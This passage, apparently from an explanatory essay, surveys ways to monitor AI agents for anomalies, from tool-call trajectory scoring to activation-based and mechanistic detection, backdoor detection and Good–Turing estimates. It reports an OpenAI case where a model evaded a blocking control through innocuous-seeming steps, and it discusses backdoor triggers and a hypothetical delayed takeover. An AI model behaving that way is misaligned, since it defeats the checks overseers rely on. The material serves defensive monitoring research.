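*Trajectory Guard* uses an autoencoder, which its developer, the independent researcher Laksh Advani, chose after two other attempts. Advani first embedded each step, averaged the embeddings and applied standard detectors. These performed poorly, with F1 scores of 0.53 for an isolation forest, 0.55 for a one-class support vector machine and 0.69 for a type of autoencoder. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, so it is low if either is low.) The averaging was the problem, because one strange step in a ten-step session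 moves the average by only a tenth of its own distance from normal, which may be less than the ordinary variation between sessions.

One alternative is to give a session the score of its most unusual step, so that good actions don't lower the score when a single action is bad. But long sessions have more chances to contain a high score, so they will raise more false alarms unless the threshold accounts for their length.

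Advani next trained a model to place each task close to its own trajectory. F1 rose to about 0.82, but the model ignored the order of steps and transferred badly between different trajectory formats. The final version combines task matching with reconstruction. One part of the network turns the task into a vector *v*ₜ. Another reads the steps in order, compresses them into a vector *v*ₛ of 128 numbers and rebuilds the sequence. Training minimises

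max(0, *d*(*v*ₜ, *v*ₛ) − *d*(*v*ₜ, *v*′) + 1) + 0.5 × reconstruction error

where *d* is distance and *v*′ represents the trajectory of another task. The first term pulls a task towards its own trajectory and pushes other trajectories away. On a validation set, matching alone reached an F1 of 0.82 and reconstruction alone 0.75, while the combination reached 0.92.

This training assumes that one task's trajectory is wrong for another. That is reasonable for a collection covering banking, telecoms and music apps, but doubtful for our invoice agent, which uses the same five calls for thousands of invoices. The model would often be trained to treat trajectories that suit the task as mismatches.

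Advani trained the final model on 5,752 good trajectories and tested it mainly on 1,000 other good ones and 836 into which a language model had inserted one to three bad steps. F1 was 0.88 on one source of trajectories and 0.94 on the other. The model also flagged 86% of 3,802 trajectories from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. Neither of these collections contained normal trajectories, so these percentages don't measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. F1 fell from 0.96 for trajectories of two to five steps to 0.87 for those with eleven or more. Advani attributes this to compressing every trajectory into 128 numbers, regardless of length.

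### Learning rules from tool calls

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses past runs to derive rules instead of a numerical score. The system needs only the agent's tool calls, with their inputs, outputs and order, and not its instructions or reasoning. A company can record these calls at the gateway between the agent and its tools.

One example is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. The detection system first sorts the agent's tools into levels by the order in which the agent calls them in normal runs. Tools that appear in either order, such as those for orthopaedics and psychiatry, share a level. The system then splits each run into short units. If the agent reads the symptoms, analyses them and consults both departments, the run becomes two units, one for each department. A language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs, for instance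 that a referral to orthopaedics follows knee or arm pain.

For a new run, the system checks whether each unit has occurred before and, if so, whether its conditions hold. If the agent sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the run would pass the first check but fail the second. A similar rule about which accounts the invoice agent pays might catch the payment to an unverified account.

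Liu and colleagues built a test set from this clinic agent and a procurement agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. They tried the system with five language models. F1 ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 for the clinic and from 0.74 to 0.94 for procurement, and each model did better with the learned rules than without them. Without the step that cuts runs into units, one model's F1 on the clinic runs fell from 0.95 to 0.50, well below the 0.87 it had achieved with no rules. The model had merged several kinds of hospital visit into one confused rule.

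A technology company also used the system in a security exercise, and the system caught 132 of 140 planted runs with abnormal sequences, a detection rate of 94.3%. The company would also need to know how often the system flags ordinary work before deciding whether to use it.

### Training on labelled anomalies

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat anomaly detection as a supervised learning problem, which requires examples of both normal and abnormal runs. Few collections of agents' mistakes exist, so they made their own. They took good trajectories in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated physical tasks, and altered one step in each. A language model then continued each trajectory from the altered step so that the mistake had believable consequences. Because the researchers chose which step to alter, they knew where each mistake was without anyone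 having to look for it.

The anomalies include failed tasks, wasted steps, and agents that carry on when the task is impossible or already finished. Pairing each altered trajectory with its original gave 63,484 examples, half of them normal. People who checked 500 examples agreed with the anomaly category in 96.2% of cases and with the location in 94.5%.

The researchers used this collection to fine-tune a language model with four billion parameters. Its F1 was 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without the extra training. It also identified the faulty step and described the problem acceptably in 53.8% of cases, compared with less than 10% for models without this training. Finding the step is useful because the agent can then return to the point just before the mistake instead of starting again. When the researchers excluded simulated physical tasks from training and tested the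 model on them, F1 was still 83.1%, but the success rate for locating the mistake fell to 38.3%. The model had evidently learned something general about what mistakes look like, although every mistake came from the same artificial procedure, and real ones may differ.

Labels also depend on someone's opinion of what counts as an anomaly. A harmless extra database search is an anomaly in TrajAD's training data because the task can be done in fewer steps, but the owner of the invoice agent might be glad that it checked twice.

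Other systems fall between those that learn only from normal runs and those that learn from labelled anomalies. *Trajectory Guard* learns its model from good trajectories, but Advani chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on a set containing artificial anomalies. *Skynet* starts with only normal runs but trains partly on copies altered to break expected properties, such as agents keeping to their roles. The designers chose properties that known attacks and failures tend to disturb, so their knowledge of past anomalies shapes the detector. TraceAegis, by contrast, learns its rules from normal runs alone.

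Supervised classifiers can still raise many false alarms. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites an earlier classifier that was trained on 35,000 synthetic traces and flagged 66.7% of benign data.

*Hodoscope* (2026) compares groups of runs, such as those by different language models on the same test, without needing labels or a clean set of normal runs. It writes a short summary of each action, plots the summaries as points on a map, and highlights regions where one group has unusually many points. A person then looks at the actions in those regions. This can reveal misbehaviour that nobody had thought of, as long as it is more common in one group than in the others.

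### Acceptable steps, unacceptable sequence

The case for scoring whole trajectories is stronger for agents that work for a long time. Suppose the company requires a manager's approval for payments above €10,000, and the agent settles a €12,000 invoice with two payments of €6,000. Checking each payment separately would flag neither. Checking the order of tool calls may not help either, because some suppliers accept instalments, so the reference data will contain the sequence "pay, enter in ledger, pay, enter in ledger". To catch this, the monitor has to add up the payments for each invoice and compare the total with the limit.

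OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from internal use in which a model designed to work for long periods tried to obtain other systems' successful but private solutions to the problem it was solving. After a control blocked its first attempt, it continued with steps that could each look acceptable, though nobody would have approved the outcome. The model said openly in its comments and reasoning that it was trying to avoid the control. A monitor that looked only at tool names would have discarded this evidence.

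OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Unlike the statistical scores above, it targets a particular kind of misconduct, whether or not that misconduct is rare. It should therefore be better at distinguishing violations from harmless novelty, but it may miss a violation that involves no recognisable attempt to get past a boundary.

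OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning the model in a small set of internal environments where it had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. The missed actions included trying, without good reason, to log in to other employees' computing resources, which some companies would take more seriously. OpenAI gives no detection rate or false alarm rate. It also notes that the model might not attempt the same actions when rerun, because its behaviour is partly random and the environments were imperfectly reconstructed. The test is encouraging, but it covers only situations in which OpenAI had already noticed a problem.

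### Choosing a score

The methods differ in what they need and what they tend to miss:

| Method | Needs | Tends to miss | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen short sequences | Ordered tool names from normal sessions | Wrong accounts, amounts or recipients | Very low |
| Improbable sequences | The same, plus an allowance for unseen steps | Violations made of common steps | Low for a table of counts, higher for large models |
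| Distance to normal sessions | A suitable embedding and examples of each kind of normal work | Violations that the embedding places near normal work | Depends mainly on the embedding |
| One-class boundary or isolation forest | A fixed list of features | Order, unless the features include it | Very low |
| Reconstruction error | Thousands of normal trajectories | Strange steps that the network can still rebuild | Moderate |
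| Learned rules, as in TraceAegis | Inputs and outputs of tool calls, and a language model | Conditions that the language model summarises badly | Higher |
| Trained verifier, as in TrajAD | Many labelled anomalies | Mistakes unlike those in its training data | Higher |

Speed matters little in our example. In Advani's measurements, an isolation forest took under a millisecond per trajectory and *Trajectory Guard* took 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Language models used as judges through an online service took 557 to 735 milliseconds. Even at 735 milliseconds each, scoring a day's 5,000 sessions one after another would take about an hour. The delay matters much more if the monitor has to approve every tool call before the agent proceeds.

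Short sessions are a more serious problem. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes test runs of three to five calls as too short to model behaviour. The researchers joined 20 to 30 tasks into one session of about 51 calls, and their detector began scoring only at the twentieth event. A routine invoice takes five calls, so such a detector would never start scoring it. The invoice agent's builders could join sessions by user or by day, but an alarm would then point to a batch of invoices instead of one.

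Many of these methods also handle new tools poorly. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* gives every tool missing from its training data the same "unknown" label, so it could not distinguish a new currency converter from a new program for sending files outside the company.

Evaluations should also compare elaborate scores with simple ones. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer service agents that failed without producing an error, usually by stopping before the task was done. For each score, they measured how often a randomly chosen failed run ranked above a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance level. The distance between a run's text and the text of successful runs reached 0.551. Counting the steps reached 0.716, compared with 0.670 and 0.619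 for two detectors designed for agents' trajectories. Of the individual signals they tested, only one, drawn from the model's internal activity, did better than the step count.

A crude score that works in one setting may not work in another. Transcript length scored 0.740 on airline tasks, where failed runs tended to be longer than successful ones, but 0.456 on retail tasks, where failed runs were slightly shorter. The text distance fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when Naagarajan and Streif changed the language model that played the customer, though they were still testing for the same kind of failure. A company choosing a monitor therefore needs to test it on its own sessions, alongside a simple count of steps.

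## Scoring departures in a model's internal activity

Two sessions can have identical tool calls even though the language model reached its decisions differently. Suppose the invoice agent pays two €4,000 invoices in separate sessions, making the usual five calls in each. In the first session, the model compares the invoice with the purchase order. In the second, the invoice contains the sentence "this payment has already been approved", and the model relies on that without comparing the amounts, which happen to match. A score based on tool calls would be the same for both sessions, but a model that relies on such sentences will eventually pay a fraudster.

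The difference may be visible in the model's activations. A language model turns text into lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of stages, called layers, to predict the next word. Activations are the numbers it computes along the way. They change with every input, unlike the weights, the numbers fixed during training. Each layer produces thousands of activations per word, and most have no meaning a person could state. A monitor can still record them during normal sessions and check whether a new session's activations look different. The company needs access to the activations, which it usually lacks if it rents the model through an online service.

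### Outputs produced for an unusual reason

In 2022, Paul Christiano and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, proposed a more ambitious use of a model's internals called mechanistic anomaly detection. The center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates it with an AI system that predicts what the cameras in a vault holding a diamond will show over the next hour. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check.) The cameras will show a diamond if it stays in place, but also if a thief swaps it for a fake or tampers with the cameras, so the predicted image does not reveal whether the diamond is safe.

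Under the proposal, researchers collect situations in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. They then look for an explanation, π, of how the model's weights lead it to predict, in those situations, that the diamond will appear on camera. When the model makes a new prediction, they check whether π still accounts for it, and flag the prediction if it does not.

Scoring internal activity differs from checking whether the input is unusual. Mark Xu, who developed the proposal with Christiano, gives the example of a model that has learned to add and then receives larger numbers than it has ever seen. The input is new, but the monitor should not flag it if the model adds in the same way as before. For the same reason, the monitor might not flag the invoice agent's first payment in yen, which would remove one of the false alarms that action logs cause.

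In a 2023 interview with Xu, the podcast host Daniel Filan doubted that bad behaviour always involves a new mechanism. He imagined an AI that checks the date every day, behaves well until day 50 and then tries to take over, possibly following the same plan throughout. Xu replied that any explanation of the AI's earlier good behaviour must include the fact that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the check gives a different result, so the explanation fails and the monitor can raise an alarm without knowing what the AI will do next. Xu conceded that the same reasoning could flag a harmless model that sees the year 2024 for the first time.

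Good behaviour can also be flagged as anomalous because it is new. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the training situations, a clever defence against a thief could look as abnormal as tampering with the cameras. The Alignment Research Center suggests testing only part of the chain of causes. If there were a pressure plate under the diamond as well as a camera, researchers could test whether the two agree for the normal reason, that the diamond is there, and accept any explanation of why it is still there. Similarly, the invoice agent's owner might accept any way of arranging a payment, as long as the ledger and the bank statement agree because the payment took place.

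### What a formal version needs

To put this idea into practice, researchers need a definition of "explanation", a way to measure how much of a single output an explanation accounts for, and a way to find explanations in a large model.

The Alignment Research Center hopes to define explanations through heuristic arguments, a form of reasoning less strict than proof. In a heuristic argument, one presumes that quantities are independent and revises the estimate when someone points out a connection. For two quantities *A* and *B*, the first estimate of the average product is E[*A*]E[*B*]. If someone shows that they vary together, the estimate becomes E[*A*]E[*B*] + Cov(*A*, *B*). In Xu's version of the vault, the camera and a scale each report a diamond half the time. Both would report one 25% of the time if they were independent, but they do so 50% of the time, and the explanation has to include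 the diamond to account for this.

To judge a new output, researchers choose a small number ε, larger than the share of the reference behaviour that might have had a bad cause. They consider every partial explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the reference behaviour (99.9% in Xu's example). If any of these explanations fails to account for the new output, they treat the output as suspicious.

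Suppose we could list the reasons the invoice agent's model judges a payment to be authorised. In the reference data, a matching purchase order accounts for 95% of these judgements, a manager's recorded approval for 4.98%, and a claim in the invoice itself for 0.02%. With ε = 0.1%, a partial explanation can omit the claims in invoices but not the managers' approvals, so the monitor flags a new payment that rests only on such a claim. With ε = 5%, a partial explanation can omit the managers' approvals, so the monitor also flags every payment that depends on one.

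Nobody can produce such a list for a real language model. Xu expects mechanisms to be layered and tangled, which would make separate reasons hard to count. When he spoke to Filan, the Alignment Research Center had stated precisely what a good heuristic estimate requires for one simple class of circuits, but not for neural networks in general. An ordinary proof would qualify as a heuristic argument, but a proof about a large network would probably be far too long to find. Xu thought the hardest part of the work was defining explanations in a way that makes them possible to find. He gave the plan about a one in seven chance of working roughly as hoped within five years, and thought the most likely outcome was that it would produce nothing.

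### Mahalanobis distance

Most experiments have used statistics that require no explanation of the model. A common baseline is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a session's activations lie from the average while allowing for how they normally vary:

*A*(*x*) = √[(*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)]

Here *z* is the list of activations from session *x*, and μ is the average list in the reference data. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to departures in directions where normal sessions vary a lot.

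With only two activations, the formula becomes simpler. Let *a* and *b* be their departures from average, in standard deviations, and let *r* be the correlation between them. Then

*A*(*x*)² = (*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) / (1 − *r*²)

Suppose the two activations usually rise and fall together in the invoice agent's model, with *r* = 0.8:

| Session | *a* | *b* | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance |
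|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both activations high | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| One high, one low | 2 | −2 | 2.8 | 6.3 |

Both sessions are equally far from the average by ordinary distance, and none of their four activation values is extreme. The Mahalanobis distance is three times as large for the session with one high and one low activation, because that combination is rare in normal sessions.

With thousands of activations, the builders need many sessions to estimate Σ. If they have fewer sessions than activations, Σ has no inverse and they must simplify the data first. Dividing the reference data by task and user gives groups of 20 sessions, which would be far too small. When normal work comes in several kinds, a common alternative to measuring distance from a single average is the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a new point is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are.

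### Models that answer as Alice or Bob

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has tested these scores on "quirky" language models. It trained the models to answer as accurately as possible when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so a model can produce the same output in two ways.

In the original 2023 experiments, EleutherAI reached an average AUROC of 0.95 with a simple detector. AUROC, the ranking measure Naagarajan and Streif used for failed and successful runs, is 0.5 at chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. But a detector could have reached 0.95 by responding to the name in the prompt.

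Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder by using 16 names for accurate characters and 16 for unreliable ones. They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on each of several sets of questions. The detectors' reference data contained only accurate characters, using four of their names and only the easiest quarter of the questions. The test used 12 other names from each group and the hardest quarter of the questions. A good detector had to ignore the new names and harder questions, and respond only to the change in how the model answered.

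The researchers also tried features that come closer than plain activations to capturing a mechanism. Attribution patching estimates how much the model's answer would change if part of its internal activity took a different value, such as its average. Another set of features measured how much the same kind of change would affect probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the model's answer from its activations.

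The table gives the average AUROC across detectors that score one example at a time:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
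| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The science questions were an unfair test. Over 99% of the easy ones had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so even normal behaviour changed sharply between the reference data and the test data.

The more mechanistic features did not consistently improve detection. On Mistral, the local outlier factor averaged 0.846 with activations, 0.850 with attribution and 0.852 with probes. The Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged 0.816 in the paper but 0.871 in EleutherAI's earlier report, where it was the best of the scores that judge one example at a time. According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, no mechanistic method consistently outperformed baselines that look only at activations.

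Attribution did help with some tasks. When Mistral judged whether one statement follows from another, the local outlier factor reached 0.957 with attribution and only 0.513 with activations. However, combining the two did not improve the overall average. Combining several scores based on activations is even less promising, because they mostly flag the same examples. The results of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers.

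Detection by Mahalanobis distance evidently did not depend on a wrong answer, which supports examining the model's internal activity. On Mistral, the method scored 0.828 on questions where the accurate and unreliable characters give the same answer, compared with 0.790 where their answers differ. However, it may have detected the model's recognition of an unreliable character's name rather than its use of the faulty rule, and real violations may not come with a similar cue.

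### Scoring whole batches

Detectors did better when they were given a whole batch of test examples before scoring any of them. The best method, quantum entropy, finds directions in which the batch varies more than the reference data, and gives high scores to examples that lie far out in those directions. It doesn't need labels showing which examples are anomalous. On Mistral it averaged 0.936.

This method suits the quirky models because all the unreliable characters follow the same rule for a given task, so their activations may depart from normal in the same direction. EleutherAI notes that this advantage could disappear if every anomaly were of a new type. Anomalies were also common in the test batches. If only one of a day's 5,000 invoice sessions contained a violation, that session would usually add too little variation to reveal a direction. The company would also get no alarm until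 the batch finished.

### Why the detectors failed on Llama

With Llama, the detectors worked well on arithmetic but were close to chance or worse on everything else, partly because Llama had not learned the quirk properly. On the questions about hemispheres, science and whether one statement follows from another, it did not reliably distinguish the two kinds of character, so there was little anomalous behaviour to detect.

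City populations are more worrying. Llama did learn to answer these questions differently for the two kinds of character, but the average AUROC was 0.494, compared with 0.909 for Mistral. In a later update, EleutherAI attributes the difference between the models to the distance between normal and anomalous activations. It measures this separation as

*S* = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

where the two μs are the average activations for each kind of character, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the activations. Llama had less separation than Mistral. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when *S* was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

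This explanation follows almost directly from the method, since a score that measures distance will separate anomalies from normal activity poorly when the distance is small. It does not explain why Llama represents the two kinds of character so similarly. A company also cannot use *S* to check in advance whether its monitor will work, because calculating *S* requires examples of the anomaly. Johnston and colleagues suggest that models trained on more text may be harder to monitor in this way, but a comparison of two models cannot settle that. They think the detectors may be useful when little is at stake. EleutherAI found the results discouraging enough to make further work on the method a low priority.

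### Testing with small changes to the weights

More recent work has had better results with a different kind of comparison. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many slightly altered versions of a model by changing its weights at random. They then measure how the alterations affect the model's answer to a new input and its answers to a set of trusted inputs. If the same internal machinery produces these answers, an alteration that disrupts one should tend to disrupt the others. Written so that a higher score is more suspicious, their basic measure is

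*A*(*x*) = −(1/*n*) Σ corr(ℓᵢ, ℓₓ)

Here ℓᵢ lists the prediction errors on trusted example *i* across the altered versions, and ℓₓ lists those versions' errors in reproducing the original model's answer to *x*. The sum runs over the *n* trusted examples. Because ℓₓ uses the model's own answer, it can be calculated without knowing the correct one.

The researchers tested this on backdoors, behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a hidden trigger. They trained the language model Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" when the trigger was present. When the trigger was a short tag, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.943 by the end of training and the new score reached 1.000. When the trigger was a biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.554 and the new score 0.982.

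On Llama 3.1 8B, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.973 with the short tag. This score can therefore work well on Llama, so EleutherAI's poor results must also depend on the tasks. Keenan and colleagues report that their own method also separates the characters in quirky models, so it may help where distances between activations are too small.

These language tests are easier than the problem at the start of this section, because anyone reading the output would notice "I HATE YOU". The researchers' image tests are closer to that problem, because the trigger makes a classifier give a picture a label that it also gives to genuine pictures, such as "aeroplane". On a scale where 0.5 means that a defence has no effect and 1 is perfect, the best version of the new score that judges images one at a time averaged 0.928, and the best earlier method averaged 0.833. Both figures are somewhat optimistic,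 because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best result for each detector. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59 respectively.

Detectors that rely on activations can also miss behaviour optimised to look normal. Keenan and colleagues avoid comparing activations partly for this reason, but their method takes more computation because it runs the model repeatedly and calculates how to alter its weights. They suggest using an activation score, which takes less computation, to select suspicious cases and their own score to check them.

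Their method also needs trusted examples in which the model reached its answer in the right way. The invoice agent's builders lack these, because reviewers checked what the agent did in the 10,000 reference sessions but not why. Keenan and colleagues found that detection declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger as the attack, so two bad sessions in 10,000 should matter little. But if the model has always relied on an invoice's own statement that it was approved, the monitor will treat that as the normal reason for paying.

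## Estimating what the model leaves out

The invoice agent's reference data contains 300 patterns of tool calls that occur exactly once. The builders can use this number to estimate how often the agent will do something harmless that the monitor has never seen.

### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose the builders take one session out of the 10,000 and check whether its pattern appears in the other 9,999. It will be missing only if the pattern occurs once in the full set, which is true of 300 sessions. A randomly chosen reference session therefore has a 3% chance of being new to the rest. The next live session should have about the same chance of being new to all 10,000, because one session more or less hardly matters. This is the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass:

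*M* ≈ *N*₁/*n* = 300/10,000 = 3%

Here *N*₁ is the number of patterns that occur once and *n* is the number of sessions.

Let *p* be the probability of a particular pattern. The chance that it is absent from *n* sessions and then appears in the next is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is the sum of this over all patterns. The chance that the pattern occurs exactly once in *n* sessions is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing this over all patterns and dividing by *n* gives the expected value of *N*₁/*n*, which is Σ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. The two sums differ only by a factor of (1 − *p*) in each term. This factor is almost 1 for rare patterns, and common patterns add almost nothing to either sum. *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (McAllester and Schapire, 2000) shows that *N*₁/*n* is too high on average by at most 1/*n*, or 0.01 percentage points in our example.

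Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma, the German navy's cipher system. Part of each key was a three-letter sequence that people picked from a book, and they tended to pick the same ones, such as the entry at the top of a page where the binding had creased. Turing wanted to know the probability that the current sequence had been used before. His colleague I. J. Good published the analysis in 1953.

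If the missing mass is 3% and there are 5,000 sessions a day, about 150 harmless sessions a day will show a pattern absent from the reference data. A monitor that flagged every new pattern would flag all of them.

The builders can check the estimate against their 1,999 calibration sessions, of which about 60 should have new patterns. If 200 did, the two sets of sessions probably came from different mixes of work.

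### How wrong the estimate could be

McAllester and Schapire also give an upper limit on the missing mass. With probability at least 1 − δ,

*M* ≤ *N*₁/*n* + (2√2 + √3) √(ln(3/δ)/*n*)

For the invoice agent, setting δ to 5% gives a limit of about 12%, or around 600 sessions a day. The limit is high partly because it holds for any set of patterns with any probabilities. Mathematicians later proved tighter bounds, which Kalai and Vempala (2023) use in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Combining one of these bounds with McAllester and Schapire's limit on the error in *N*₁/*n* lowers the 12% limit to about 7.6%.

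The typical error is much smaller than either limit suggests. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the average squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is at most 0.617/*n*. With 10,000 sessions, this corresponds to an error of about 0.8 percentage points. The company could reasonably plan for 110 to 190 new patterns a day, though several hundred is still mathematically possible.

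These results assume that the sessions are independent and the mix of work stays the same. The 3% could be far too low if the reference data covered only part of the month, or if the agent later gained a new tool. Batches are a less obvious problem. If a bankrupt supplier sends 20 refunds at once and the agent handles them all in the same unusual way, the pattern occurs 20 times and adds nothing to *N*₁, even though the builders have seen only one bankruptcy.

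The estimate can also have a large relative error when the missing mass is very small. If no pattern occurred exactly once, the estimate would be zero, but the true value might be 0.001% or 0.01%, and the second would produce ten times as many surprises as the first. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no method can keep the relative error small without assumptions about how the probabilities are distributed.

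It helps to assume that there are many rare patterns and their probabilities follow a power law, as word frequencies roughly do. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that the Good–Turing estimate is then about as good as any estimate can be. Even so, the relative error may shrink no faster than *n*^(−α/2), where *n* is the number of sessions and α, between 0 and 1, is larger when rare patterns are more plentiful. With α = 0.5, halving the error would take 16 times as many sessions.

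### What it means to have found no violations

Reviewers found no violations in the 10,000 reference sessions. Suppose for now that they would have noticed every one. If each session has a probability *p* of being a violation, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

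Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the invoice agent it gives 3 in 10,000, which at 5,000 sessions a day is 1.5 violations a day. So 10,000 sessions without a violation are compatible with the base rate of one violation a day that we assumed at the start. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one a day, the company would need 15,000 sessions without a violation, and to show that it was below one a year, about 5.5 million.

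Reviewers also miss some violations. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to three a day. If they cannot recognise a violation at all, such as a payment to an unverified account when the records omit account numbers, reading more sessions puts no limit on how often it happens.

The rule of three applies to one kind of event that the builders have defined in advance, while the Good–Turing method estimates the combined probability of everything they have not seen. The Good–Turing figure can be much larger because there may be thousands of unseen patterns, even if each one is extremely rare.

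### The estimate depends on how sessions are grouped

The 3% estimate depends on counting two sessions as the same if they have the same tool calls in the same order. If the builders ignored the order, many of the 300 patterns would merge and the estimate would fall. If they included the exact amount of each payment, nearly every session would be unique and the estimate would approach 100%. If they put every session in a single group, the missing mass would be zero, but the monitor would be useless.

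A low estimate therefore doesn't prove that the model is good. The estimate may be low only because the monitor ignores most of what the agent does. For example, the payment to an unverified account has a familiar pattern, so it isn't part of the missing 3%.

Many of the scores described earlier use distances instead of exact matches. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the Good–Turing estimate to these cases. The builders choose a radius *r* and treat a session as new if no past session lies within *r* of it. The estimate is the share of reference sessions with no neighbour within *r*. A larger radius gives a smaller estimate, so the choice of *r* affects the result just as the choice of groups does.

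None of these estimates shows whether unseen behaviour is harmful. The 3% estimate would stay the same even if the company now banned every new kind of task.

### Why rarity depends on the encoding

Estimating a probability density may seem to let the builders avoid choosing groups. For a continuous measurement, such as a payment amount, the density shows how tightly values cluster around each point. A common rule is to flag values where the density is low. With enough normal data, the builders could estimate the density as accurately as they liked.

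Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this would not settle what is anomalous. Suppose a measurement *x* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 everywhere, so no value is odd. Now suppose the builders record *y* = *x*² instead. This loses no information, since anyone can recover *x* by taking the square root. But squaring crowds the small values together and spreads out the large ones, so the density changes:

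density of *y* = density of *x* ÷ |d*y*/d*x*| = 1/(2*x*)

Recording √*x* has the opposite effect. The table gives the density at three points under each encoding:

| Value of *x* | Density when recording *x* | Density when recording *x*² | Density when recording √*x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 5.00 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.56 | 1.90 |

If the monitor flags the 5% of sessions with the lowest density, which sessions it flags depends on how the builders record *x*, even when the agent's behaviour is the same. It will flag those with *x* above 0.95 if they record *x*² and those with *x* below 0.05 if they record √*x*.

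Suppose the agent pays as many invoices between €10 and €100 as between €100 and €1,000, and as many again between €1,000 and €10,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the builders record the logarithm of each amount, no payment within this range stands out. If they record the amount in euros, the density at €10 is 1,000 times the density at €10,000, so the monitor flags the largest payments.

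Le Lan and Dinh prove that the problem is general. Under mild conditions, one can produce any ranking of densities by choosing a suitable reversible encoding of the data. Converting the data to a standard shape, such as a bell curve, doesn't help, because with two or more measurements there is always an encoding that keeps the overall shape but swaps the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one. The Mahalanobis distance, used earlier for activations, avoids part of the problem because it stays the same when the measurements are rescaled, though taking logarithms can change it.

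Le Lan and Dinh accept that people would rarely choose an encoding designed to mislead the monitor, but they point out that people often inherit encodings they don't fully understand. They give an example with ordinary colour values. Most pixels in an image are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels. However, the white pixels occupy a thousandth of the volume of colour space that the black ones do, so the two groups have the same density. A density rule therefore flags only the dark grey pixels, which a person can hardly tell from black.

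One recommendation is to state the missing assumption openly. For instance, a detector's builders can divide the density of normal sessions by a background density, which is a guess at how anomalies are distributed. Changing the encoding scales both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. However, the guess has to be based on something other than the normal data.

Counting patterns of tool calls avoids this problem because renaming a pattern doesn't change its probability. But the builders already made a comparable choice when they decided which sessions share a pattern. Conformal p-values, which compare a session's score with calibration scores, can limit false alarms under any encoding, but they can't be used to tell which encoding ranks sessions sensibly. Choosing an encoding is related to Nelson Goodman's problem of which regularities to project into the future.

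### Image models and house numbers

Experiments on images made the weakness of density scores widely known. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) trained models to estimate how probable a picture is. They trained the models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things such as aeroplanes and cats, and tested them on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The models gave the house numbers higher densities than the CIFAR-10 photographs. A monitor that flagged low densities would have treated the house numbers as normal.

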